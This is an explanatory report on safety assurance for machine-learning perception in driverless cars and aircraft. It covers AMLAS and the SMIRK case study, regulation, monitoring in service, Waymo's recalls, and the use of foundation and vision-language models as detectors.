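*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published by the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), gives developers more help with the argument. It divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a ready-made GSN pattern with the project's own claims and evidence.

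AMLAS covers only the machine learning component. It takes the system's safety requirements as input and records the assumption that they are correct, which the safety case for the whole system must support. It also focuses on supervised learning that ends before the network enters service. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) have since extended it in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*.

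Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to build a complete, public safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. A radar finds objects in the car's path, and a neural network checks the camera image to see whether each object is a pedestrian. A monitor then rejects detections that do not resemble the pedestrians in the training data. If it rejects one, the car does not brake and leaves the situation to the driver.

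The team tested the network on 208,884 simulated images that it had not used in training:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

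The monitor brought false detections within the system's limit, but it made misses within 50 metres almost 18 times as common. This evidence therefore supports the claim about false braking and weakens the claim about missed pedestrians. A diagram that connected the monitor only to false braking would omit the increase in misses.

The last row appears to contain a mistake. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. The complete system passes at 3% and fails at 1%, yet Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all its requirements. The inconsistency remained even though the team had formally inspected the requirements document and followed a structured method. Outsiders can find it only because the team published the whole case.

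SMIRK also braked in all 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. It never braked for other objects, but these were simple shapes such as cones and cylinders, so the result is weak evidence of how it would respond to dogs or rubbish bins. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

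Even this system, which had a very restricted ODD, needed all 34 AMLAS documents and other artefacts. The companies involved were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, which may help explain why complete public assurance cases are rare.

### Adelard's templates

Adelard's templates, which Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl, cover more of the system than AMLAS does. They deal with requirements, hazard analysis, monitors, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes over time. Bloomfield and colleagues call the templates scaffolding and expect developers to adapt the reasoning rather than fill them in like a form.

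The sensor template first separates the network's performance from conventional matters such as resistance to heat. It then supports the performance claim with two kinds of evidence. Evidence about the development process, such as the suitability of the algorithm and the data, gives the assessor some initial confidence, which real and simulated trials then raise or lower. A side claim has to justify how the two kinds of evidence combine. Bloomfield and colleagues call this step extremely important and technically challenging, and suggest conservative Bayesian inference for it.

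The template also lists likely defeaters with possible responses. For example, if the trials may have left out critical situations, the developer can inject faults based on known incidents. The template offers only better models or further research as a response to two defeaters. Engineers lack validated models for inferring a sensor's reliability from the available evidence, and performance metrics for machine learning are hard to compare and combine. Both defeaters apply directly to the pedestrian detector's goal for all other conditions.

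### What driverless vehicle developers have published

Companies that operate driverless vehicles have mostly published the outline of their reasoning. Beuse stated the top claim of Uber's case as "our vehicles are sufficiently safe to be on public roads". Waymo described its approach in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on structuring such cases in GSN, notes that manufacturers often disclose their approaches in text-based safety reports. Outsiders can use these reports to judge whether a company has considered a topic, but they cannot trace a claim to the test data as they can with SMIRK.

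The 2026 SAE paper *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* proposes combining the two standards. UL 4600 supplies the claims and their structure, and covers infrastructure and company processes as well as the vehicle. ISO 5083 supplies methods for design, verification and validation, along with risk criteria and validation metrics. The combination makes sense because UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, but a developer would still need a credible way to show that a neural network meets the criteria.

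### Confirmation bias, false precision and paperwork

Critics doubt that writing such a case makes a system safer. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who have to show a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Leveson would have them look for ways it is unsafe. For the detector's goal for all other conditions, that might mean testing whether it detects a person dressed to match a hedge, rather than producing another coverage report.

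The standard example of a failed safety case is that of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had not identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades, had undermined work on the safety case. He recommended shorter documents, called "risk cases", written by people close to the aircraft.

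Another criticism is that nobody can calculate how much confidence a whole case deserves. If a conclusion depends on two claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that both are true may be as low as 90%. With 20 such claims, the chance that all are true is 36% if they are independent, and could be zero in the worst case. Robin Bloomfield and colleagues describe the "calculus of confidence" as very much a research topic, and in many situations expect a qualitative verdict such as "adequate". Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby have since argued that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) takes the same position.

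Cases can also become so long that reviewers lose sight of the product. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) says that when a case runs to hundreds of pages, reviewers have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument. Some give up and mainly check the presentation. Case writers make this worse when they assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

### Defeaters, Assurance 2.0 and independent challenge

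In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby responded to such problems with a stricter method. It uses the five blocks to limit the forms an argument can take. Developers should make as many steps as possible deductive, and they must search systematically for defeaters and record their answers to them. A claim counts as justified only when this search has left no doubt that would overturn it.

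In the detector's case, someone might object that engineers staged all 1,500 low-sun encounters on a dry track, although wet roads reflect the sun. The developer could stage more encounters on a wet surface or narrow the claim to dry roads. It could also argue that the effect is small and accept the objection as a "residual doubt". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to general-purpose models, explains that a case fails if nobody can remove or mitigate a significant doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets practitioners set the threshold for a "significant" doubt, so a biased team could still call an awkward one minor.

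This is a reason to involve people with no stake in the conclusion. They can write a counter-case, which argues that the top claim is false and which the developer must then answer. Adelard tried a milder version in two workshops, where defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters in its templates. Independent reviewers still need enough time and knowledge of the product to find more than presentation errors.

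*LLMs as Judges* explores using language models to review GSN cases. This might help find inconsistencies such as SMIRK's two limits, which a reviewer can find by comparing documents. A model that reads only the case would have more difficulty finding a hazard that is missing from it.

Defeaters seem to be less common in published assurance cases than in the theory. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers and often found partial cases that mentioned no defeaters. Its seven categories are based on six safety arguments from ten papers, and one source was the researchers' own work on small drones. Such a small collection can suggest questions for reviewers, but it is weak evidence of which defeaters are most common in industry.

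### Do assurance cases find errors?

Evidence about whether the method works comes mainly from practitioners' opinions. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people, most of whom had prepared safety cases. All of them relied on review to gain confidence in a case, and many considered discussion between authors and reviewers essential. Twelve had used defeaters or similar counter-arguments. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues had earlier studied practitioners' perceptions in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

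Studies of this kind can show how engineers use assurance cases and what they find helpful, but not whether a case reveals errors that testing and ordinary reviews would have missed. People who have spent years preparing cases may also overestimate their value. A direct test would be to give several teams the same design with known faults planted in it, have only some of them build an assurance case, and count the faults each team finds.

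## Getting the evidence assessed and keeping it valid after release

The developer of the pedestrian detector wrote the assurance case and wants to sell the car, so someone else should judge whether the evidence is good enough. In aviation and in most large car markets, a public authority does this before the product goes on sale. In the United States, carmakers mostly judge their own vehicles, and the authorities intervene after the vehicles go on sale.

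### Who judges, and what they can refuse

EASA examines the evidence while an aircraft is still in development and can refuse to approve it. Following the concept paper does not guarantee approval, because EASA disclaims any "warranty of fitness to obtain a final EASA approval". In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that other aviation authorities determine what expertise, audit access and test evidence they need to check an applicant's claims, and what may require independent assessment.

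Cars in Europe and Japan need type approval. A national authority assesses one vehicle type, often with help from a testing company, and the manufacturer can then sell every car built to that design. The invented car would need approval for its automatic braking under UN Regulation No. 152, which includes track tests with a pedestrian dummy. These tests would expose a detector that often fails, but there are far too few of them to check a limit of one miss per million encounters.

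American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls once the vehicles are on the road. States can require permits for driverless cars and restrict where they operate.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the safety case, but the assessor may work for the developer if the two are sufficiently separate. An assessor can refuse to confirm that the case conforms to the standard, but because the standard is usually voluntary, a refusal may not stop a driverless taxi from operating. Private certifiers such as TÜV AUSTRIA can also withhold a certificate, but the developer pays them and can hire another certifier instead.

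### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task without a human driver. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that they share technical requirements but have different legal effects. Countries can write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law and enforce it through type approval or self-certification. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals.

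Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote, but the treaty procedure takes longer.

A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the regulation relies more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The authority audits the safety management system, which is the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, and the manufacturer submits a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated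 driving systems*. The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities can also demand demonstrations or further tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

This is close to UL 4600's approach and has the same weakness. It requires the system to drive at least as well as a competent human, but the developer still has to turn that into a limit on missed pedestrians. Two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions, and the more lenient authority's approval would then also be valid in the stricter country. At a January 2026 meeting, Switzerland asked whether certain powers in the draft would also belong to authorities that receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom replied that only the granting authority would have them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).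 GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists a November 2026 guidance document that is meant to make authorities apply the rules more consistently.

### The European Union's rules

The EU has approved driverless vehicles under its own rules since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires the manufacturer to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. But a manufacturer may register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under these rules. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* made unlimited numbers possible, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The invented taxi would still be subject to the limit.

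The valet parking rules include track tests for perception. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and the car must stop before it each time. A car that passes each test once could still have a failure rate of about 30%, since a car with that rate has about a 6% chance of passing all eight.

The object is also oddly defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system *is able to detect*, and the manufacturer specifies it. Read literally, this definition would let a manufacturer whose system cannot detect a crawling toddler specify a larger child. Other provisions limit this loophole. The car must avoid all collisions with road users in its path, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can order additional tests.

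### Approvals so far

The known approvals for cars cover complete driving functions. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) created the first international route to approval for a system that takes over from the driver for extended periods. It covers automated lane keeping, which is Level 3 on the car industry's automation scale. Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h.

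BMW's newer approval for hands-off driving in the iX3 falls under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The car steers and changes lanes while a camera checks that the driver is watching the road. The driver remains responsible for noticing anything the system misses, so the approval is less significant for perception than it may appear.

This kind of approval depends on the cameras, the brakes, the speed limit and the driver's role as well as the neural network. It therefore does not carry over when a supplier installs the same network in another car.

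EASA describes AI assistance for pilots as something companies are exploring, and its September 2026 paper names no approved product. The paper is a policy overview, so it might not mention an approval for a minor function. Daedalean's landing system had flown only on uncertified processors when EASA used it as an example. The Collins altitude adviser has a certification route agreed with the FAA, but the adviser does not use perception.

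Certificates for ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600 do not replace any of these approvals, and their value depends on what the certifier examined. A certificate for a company's development procedures provides no evidence of a particular detector's miss rate. A certificate for a detector applies only to the version and operating domain that the certifier assessed.

### Monitoring the claims after release

Clause 13 of SOTIF requires the developer to plan, before release, how it will monitor the function in service. If the developer learns of a new hazard, or finds that a known one is more common than expected, it has to reassess the risk and, if necessary, change or restrict the function.

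UL 4600 links this monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI tests a particular claim by comparing a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is probably false, and the developer must correct the product or the argument even if nobody has been hurt.

A count of hazardous misses would be a poor SPI for the pedestrian detector. A fleet of 20,000 cars has about a million relevant encounters a year, so the budget allows one hazardous miss a year. Even if the true rate were exactly one a year, two or more misses would occur by chance in 26% of years. The developer could need many years of data to tell whether the true rate was one a year or two.

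More frequent events give faster answers:

- **Low-sun encounters.** The safety case assumes 100 per million encounters. Each car can work out the sun's position from its clock, location and heading, without relying on the image. If the fleet recorded more than 130 in a year, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since the count normally varies by about 10.
- **Disagreements between sensors.** Each time the radar detects a pedestrian whom the camera missed, the developer learns about a camera failure without an accident.
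- **Hard braking by the driver.** If the driver brakes sharply for a pedestrian whom neither sensor reported, both sensors may have failed. The driverless taxi has no driver to provide this evidence.

The developer still has to look at the recordings to find out what happened, because drivers also brake for dogs and potholes. A driver who never saw the pedestrian would not brake at all.

### A retrained detector

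Suppose the recordings show that the camera often misses people under large umbrellas. The developer adds 5,000 umbrella encounters to the training data and retrains the network. All 30 million weights may change, so the developer needs to work out which evidence still applies.

| Evidence | Does it survive retraining? |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and budget of one miss per million encounters | Yes, if the car's speed, use and driver's role have not changed |
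| Definition of the operating domain | Only after a review, because it may need a parameter for umbrellas |
| Old recordings and their labels | Yes, but the developer needs a new test set if failures on the old one guided the retraining |
| Measured miss rates and stability tests | No, the developer must repeat them with the new network |
| Track tests of the whole car | Partly, because images recorded before the car brakes remain usable |
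| Monitor based on the network's features | No, because the features have changed |
| Monitor based on speed and brightness | Yes, unless the operating domain has changed |
| Tests of the radar alone | Yes |
| Evidence that the radar covers the camera's misses | No, because the camera may now miss different people |

A new network can miss fewer pedestrians overall and still fail in cases the old one handled. Suppose the old camera network missed the pedestrian in 14 of 100,000 test encounters and the new one misses 12. The new network might have fixed five of the old failures and introduced three others. Even if the radar detected the pedestrian in all 14 of the old failures, the developer still has to check whether it detects the pedestrian in the three new ones.

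The developer could also run the new network in shadow mode, installing it in customers' cars without connecting it to the brakes, and compare its output with that of the old network. After a month, the fleet would have about 83,000 encounters. If the new network detected every pedestrian the old one detected, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 36 newly introduced misses per million encounters. Lowering that bound to one per million would take three years. However, shadow mode would quickly reveal a serious mistake in the retraining, and its recordings would come from the roads where customers drive.

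Unchanged parts can also become unsafe. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The feature had not changed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. Similarly, the pedestrian detector's brake controller might wait for three detections in a row. If the new network's boxes flickered more than the old one's, the same controller would brake later.

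EASA does not accept online learning, in which a model continues to change in service. As the table suggests, this would be hard to approve because if every car learned from its own journeys, the fleet would soon contain 20,000 different networks, each with its own untested failures.

EASA's guidance sets out which objectives an applicant must meet again when the airport, task, software or hardware changes between approved versions. Changes to the detector can be divided the same way. If the car were sold in a snowier country, the developer would have to reassess the evidence on the operating domain, data and performance, even if the network's weights stayed the same. Adding cyclist detection would introduce new hazards and labels. A new processor would leave the training data valid, but the developer would have to check again that the installed network produced the same bounding boxes as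 the trained one.

Software used in retraining may need its own evidence. EASA accepts that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a labelling tool drew the boxes for the 5,000 umbrella encounters and people checked only a sample, the developer of an aircraft system would probably have to qualify the tool.

### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo's driverless cars are a public example of monitoring and correction in service. They repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes during 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring incidents, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the autumn ones.

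| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cases in Phoenix of cars driving past ramp closure signs into construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed on 25 June |
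| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents in closed lanes | Stopped freeway driving nationwide after California's ban and issued another recall |

The day after the last of these incidents, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and still had no software remedy at the end of November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

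Waymo filed a second recall on the same day for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November.

The record partly supports relying on monitoring. Waymo discovered the first known school bus incident itself, on 22 September 2025, before any police citation for the behaviour. It had installed a correction in every affected car by 17 November and reported no collisions. But corrections can fail. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the school bus remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it was examining had happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens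 probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

The freeway remedy raises the same problem of evidence. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the June update, too soon to observe many real closures, so it presumably relied mainly on simulation and other tests. To show with 95% confidence that its cars entered fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures they encountered, Waymo would have needed them to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any.

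Perception was only part of the problem. Waymo attributed the spring incidents to cars that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both, but it did not give a number for each cause. In an earlier recall over flooded roads, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected the water and slowed down but did not stop, so more pictures of floods would not necessarily have helped.

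### What the crash figures show about perception

Waymo's overall crash record looks much better than this list of incidents. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). This is substantial evidence about the complete system on the roads where Waymo operates. The company chose the comparison and did the analysis itself, but injury crashes are common enough that such a large difference is hard to explain by chance.

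At the 2013 US death rate that RAND used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles, so a fleet that drove that far without a death would barely have shown that it was no worse than they are. The national rate also includes rural roads and long motorway journeys, so the right comparison rate for a city taxi may be lower, and showing that a fleet is no worse would then take even more miles.

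The average can also hide a serious problem in a rare condition. Suppose the cars have 100 times as many injury crashes as human drivers in a condition that accounts for 1 in 10,000 miles, and 82% fewer everywhere else. The overall reduction would still be 81%, and nobody could notice the difference in the published figure.

The 270 million miles also come from successive software versions. The school bus behaviour first appeared in the August 2025 release, so earlier miles are not evidence about that behaviour.

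The figures give even less information about the perception system. The crash data omit cases where a car's camera misses a pedestrian but the car still stops because its lidar or radar detects them, or where the pedestrian steps back. They can also include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car whose perception worked perfectly. The eleven closed-lane incidents in autumn added no crashes to Waymo's total, and the developer of the pedestrian detector would have the same difficulty with harmless misses. Measuring perception requires recordings of ordinary encounters as well as crashes, and a reliable way to establish who was in the road.

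## Using a pretrained general-purpose model as the perception component

So far, the developer of the pedestrian detector has trained its own network on pictures it collected for the purpose. It could instead start from a model that another company trained on a huge collection of pictures from the web. Engineers call this a foundation model because they can build many applications on it. A vision model turns a picture into features. A vision-language model also handles text, so a user can give it a picture of a street and ask for a list of the pedestrians.

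The developer could use such a model as delivered or retrain it on labelled street images (transfer learning, or fine-tuning). Either way, the model's abilities come largely from training that the developer did not plan and probably cannot inspect.

### EASA's rules for bought-in models

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper allows applicants to reuse open-source and commercial off-the-shelf models. Under objective RU-01, the applicant first compares the model's intended behaviour, ODD and performance with what the new application needs, and also checks the technical documentation, the licence and the required assurance level. Under RU-02, the applicant analyses the model's functions to confirm that they suit the requirements and architecture of the machine learning constituent.

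RU-01 works best for a model with a defined purpose, such as finding runways at one airport. A general-purpose vision model may have no ODD to compare. Its training images also differ from those a car's camera captures, since photographers tend to center people in the frame and in good light. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, a 2025 survey, calls the gap between web training and the needs of driving a primary challenge.

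EASA then divides the remaining objectives between the supplier's documentation and the applicant's own work:

| Work | Model used as bought | Model fine-tuned by the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the ODD (DA-03) | Applicant, taking the supplier's stated operating conditions into account | Applicant, with attention to new or changed parameters |
| Collecting, labelling and checking data (DM-01 to DM-05, DM-07) | Applicant, for the test set only | Applicant, for all its data sets, with a possible exemption from DM-05 |
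| Separating training, validation and test data (DM-06) | Does not apply | Applicant |
| Training records, generalisation bound and stability of training (LM-03 to LM-08, LM-11) | Supplier's documentation if sufficient, otherwise the applicant | Applicant |
| Verifying the trained model, including its stability and robustness (LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-15) | Applicant, unless the model comes with a version verified on a target platform | Applicant |
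| Methods for explaining the model (EXP-03) | Supplier's documentation if sufficient, otherwise other means | Supplier's material, with additions for the fine-tuned model |

The supplier of a web-trained model is unlikely to provide a generalisation bound for pedestrians at dusk, so the applicant would have to meet LM-04, and can do so by deriving a bound from an independent test set. LM-11 is harder to meet, because the developer cannot afford to train the whole model ten times from different starting weights. It could repeat the fine-tuning ten times, but all ten networks would start from the same pretrained weights and could share weaknesses.

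The rules for fine-tuning set much stricter requirements for the applicant's data than for the supplier's. If the supplier trained on two billion images and the applicant adds a million, the detailed data objectives cover about 0.05% of the total. EASA does apply RU-02 and RU-03 to the original model, but these concern its functions rather than its data.

### Deactivating functions that share weights

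Under RU-03, the applicant analyses which functions of the bought-in model it does not need and prepares to deactivate them. In ordinary software, an engineer can find the code for an unused function and block every path to it. A vision-language model may be able to read signs and describe the weather, but it uses many of the same weights for these tasks as for finding pedestrians. EASA does not explain how to deactivate an ability in such a model.

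The developer could try several methods:

- **Removing whole parts.** If the detector needs only the model's visual features, the developer can leave out the part that generates text.
- **Restricting inputs and outputs.** The developer can fix the question put to the model and discard any answer that is not a box with a permitted label.
- **Changing the weights.** Engineers can retrain a model to suppress an ability, but this may also make it worse at finding pedestrians, so they have to repeat the tests.

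Removing the text generator or filtering the output stops unwanted answers from reaching the brake controller, but an unused ability can still affect the bounding boxes. For instance, a model that has learned to read might mistake a person carrying a printed placard for an advertisement. The developer can test for this with placards, posters and slogans on clothing, but must guess which abilities might interfere. RU-03 therefore gives much weaker assurance for a neural network than for software with separate functions.

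### Generative AI in EASA's drafts

It is unclear whether these rules apply to vision-language models. Issue 2 covers machine learning, including deep learning, but leaves hybrid AI to later issues. Hybrid AI combines machine learning with methods that reason from explicit logic or knowledge. EASA puts generative AI based on large language models in this category, as does *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia.

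This classification is odd because a language model by itself is a deep neural network with no separate logic or knowledge base. It also means that a vision network bought from a supplier falls under Issue 2, while a vision-language model built around the same network may not.

EASA's draft rules, NPA 2025-07, cover supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA plans to add hybrid and generative systems later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

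Proposed Issue 03 appears to go further. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft includes large language models and permits off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality, but does not specify those limits. The draft covers systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts and excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any task. A general-purpose model that only draws boxes around pedestrians would presumably qualify if EASA judges the application rather than everything the model could do. In September 2026, EASA still listed large language models among the emerging technologies it planned to discuss with industry.

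NASA's software assurance guidance explicitly covers foundation models, including fine-tuned ones. It recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case.

### What pretraining does to the evidence

A developer that does not know what is in the training data cannot show that the data cover the ODD. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive data requirements from safety requirements, but the supplier chose its web images before the detector had any safety requirements. The developer can answer UL 4600's prompts about labelling, gaps and biases for its own images, but may be unable to answer them for the supplier's.

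Test sets may also lose their independence from the training data. In the detector's assurance case, 100,000 recorded encounters without a miss would support a limit of 30 misses per million. If 90% of the encounters came from public videos that the supplier had used in training, only 10,000 would be independent, and the limit would rise to 300 per million. The developer may be unable to find out the percentage. EASA's objective on separating data sets, DM-06, does not apply to models used as bought, but the applicant can still require independence when it specifies the test data under DA-04.

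The safest remedy is to record new encounters after the supplier has frozen the weights. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the developer also needs an assurance that the supplier will not train later versions on the test images.

Runtime monitoring also becomes harder, because a monitor that measures how far an image lies from the training data needs those data, or at least their features. The developer can use its own images as the reference instead, but the monitor may then reject scenes that the model learned to handle during pretraining.

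However, pretraining may make the detector more robust. Pretraining data collected from the web probably includes people in raincoats, carnival costumes and wheelchairs, even if the developer recorded none of them. The model may therefore cope with conditions that nobody listed in the ODD, which coverage counts cannot address.

### Tests on driving images

*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It compares ten general-purpose models with two specialised detectors, YOLOv5 and RT-DETRv4, on PeSOTIF. This is a set of 1,126 pictures chosen to expose perception weaknesses of the kind SOTIF addresses, such as those caused by fog, glare or overturned lorries.

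The general-purpose models received no extra training for the task. The team drew rulers along two edges of each picture to help the models give coordinates. Google's Gemini 3 achieved a mean average precision of 0.695, higher than either specialised detector. Under this measure, a box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. In natural bad weather and poor light, the best general-purpose models also found over 25% more objects than YOLOv5.

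The advantage depended on the rulers. Without them, Gemini 3's score fell to 0.525, and RT-DETRv4 beat every general-purpose model on all three measures. The specialised detectors also did better on pictures with artificially added disturbances, such as synthetic glare. The comparison may favour the general-purpose models, because PeSOTIF dates from 2023 and its pictures could have been in their training data.

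For assurance purposes, the rulers, the wording of the question and the program that reads the answer are part of the perception component, so the developer has to freeze and test them together with the weights. Zhou and colleagues could not repeat the test without rulers on xAI's Grok 2 because the model was no longer available. A developer that relies on a supplier's online service could likewise lose the ability to reproduce its own safety evidence.

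In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) obtained worse results on an apparently easier task. They gave three models 1,000 daytime pictures taken in Boston by a car's front camera and asked them to list the road users and traffic lights, without drawing boxes around them. Two people had labelled the same pictures.

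| Model | Pictures with a completely correct list | Objects overlooked | Objects invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 2,862 | 1,418 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 2,123 | 154 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 1,591 | 252 |

The percentages are a harsh measure, because an answer that lists seven cars instead of eight counts as entirely wrong. The models were old by the time the study appeared in September 2026, so newer ones may do much better. The number of overlooked objects is still worrying for a braking function. The models had instructions to ignore pedestrians on pavements, so the test did not cover a child about to step into the road.

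In another test, of a runtime check, LLaVA answered the same question five times, and GPT-4o checked whether the first answer agreed with the others. The check rejected 305 of 310 wrong answers, but also 633 of 690 correct ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and wrong answers, was 53%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. LLaVA produced only 78 completely correct lists in the main test, so the two tests must have defined a correct answer differently, which makes these figures hard to interpret.

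Each model took about six seconds to respond, and a car at 60 km/h travels 100 metres in that time. Zhou and colleagues also found general-purpose models too slow for real-time driving and suggested using them as safety validators that check a specialised detector. A slow validator could search recordings for people the pedestrian detector missed, which would help the developer find new triggers, but it could not help the car brake.

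The developer could also train a smaller, faster network to imitate the large model, a process called distillation. The small network would need its own tests, because it could copy the large model's errors and add new ones.

SOTIF applies to a driving function whatever kind of model it uses. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that functions based on vision-language models fall outside ISO 26262 and SOTIF because the standards give little concrete guidance on verifying them. But neither standard explains how to assess a component whose behaviour can change with the wording of a question.

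### When there are no boxes to check

Some driving systems use an end-to-end model that turns camera images directly into steering and braking, without producing a list of objects. In a vision-language-action model, the passenger can also give instructions in ordinary language.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for one such model, SimLingo, which drives in a simulator using a camera. They started with the ISO 26262 hazard analysis and considered nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing. They wrote two reusable GSN patterns, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Earlier methods for building safety cases did not address instructions from users.

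The perception part of the case is much less developed. One goal is that SimLingo processes camera information "properly", which is far vaguer than a limit on missed pedestrians. The hazard analysis is also an awkward fit because it looks for malfunctions. If a passenger says "reverse" and the car backs into a child it failed to recognise, the cause may be an insufficiency or foreseeable misuse, which SOTIF covers, rather than a malfunction.

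An end-to-end design removes several of the points at which engineers would normally assess perception:

- **Error rates.** UL 4600 asks for false negative and false positive rates for perception, but a steering command does not show whether the model missed a pedestrian.
- **Sensor checks.** A monitor cannot compare radar detections with the camera network's boxes if the network draws none.
- **Recorded encounters.** A detector can process old recordings without affecting what happens in them. If an end-to-end model steers differently from the original driver, the rest of the recording no longer shows what its camera would have seen.
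- **Investigations.** After the Tempe crash, investigators could follow the software's changing classifications of the woman. An end-to-end model might leave only images and driving commands.

Developers can also train the model to produce bounding boxes or a spoken commentary, but these may not reflect what determined its driving. A model could report a pedestrian but brake only because the car ahead had braked. The developer can test this in a simulator by removing only the pedestrian and checking whether the car still brakes.

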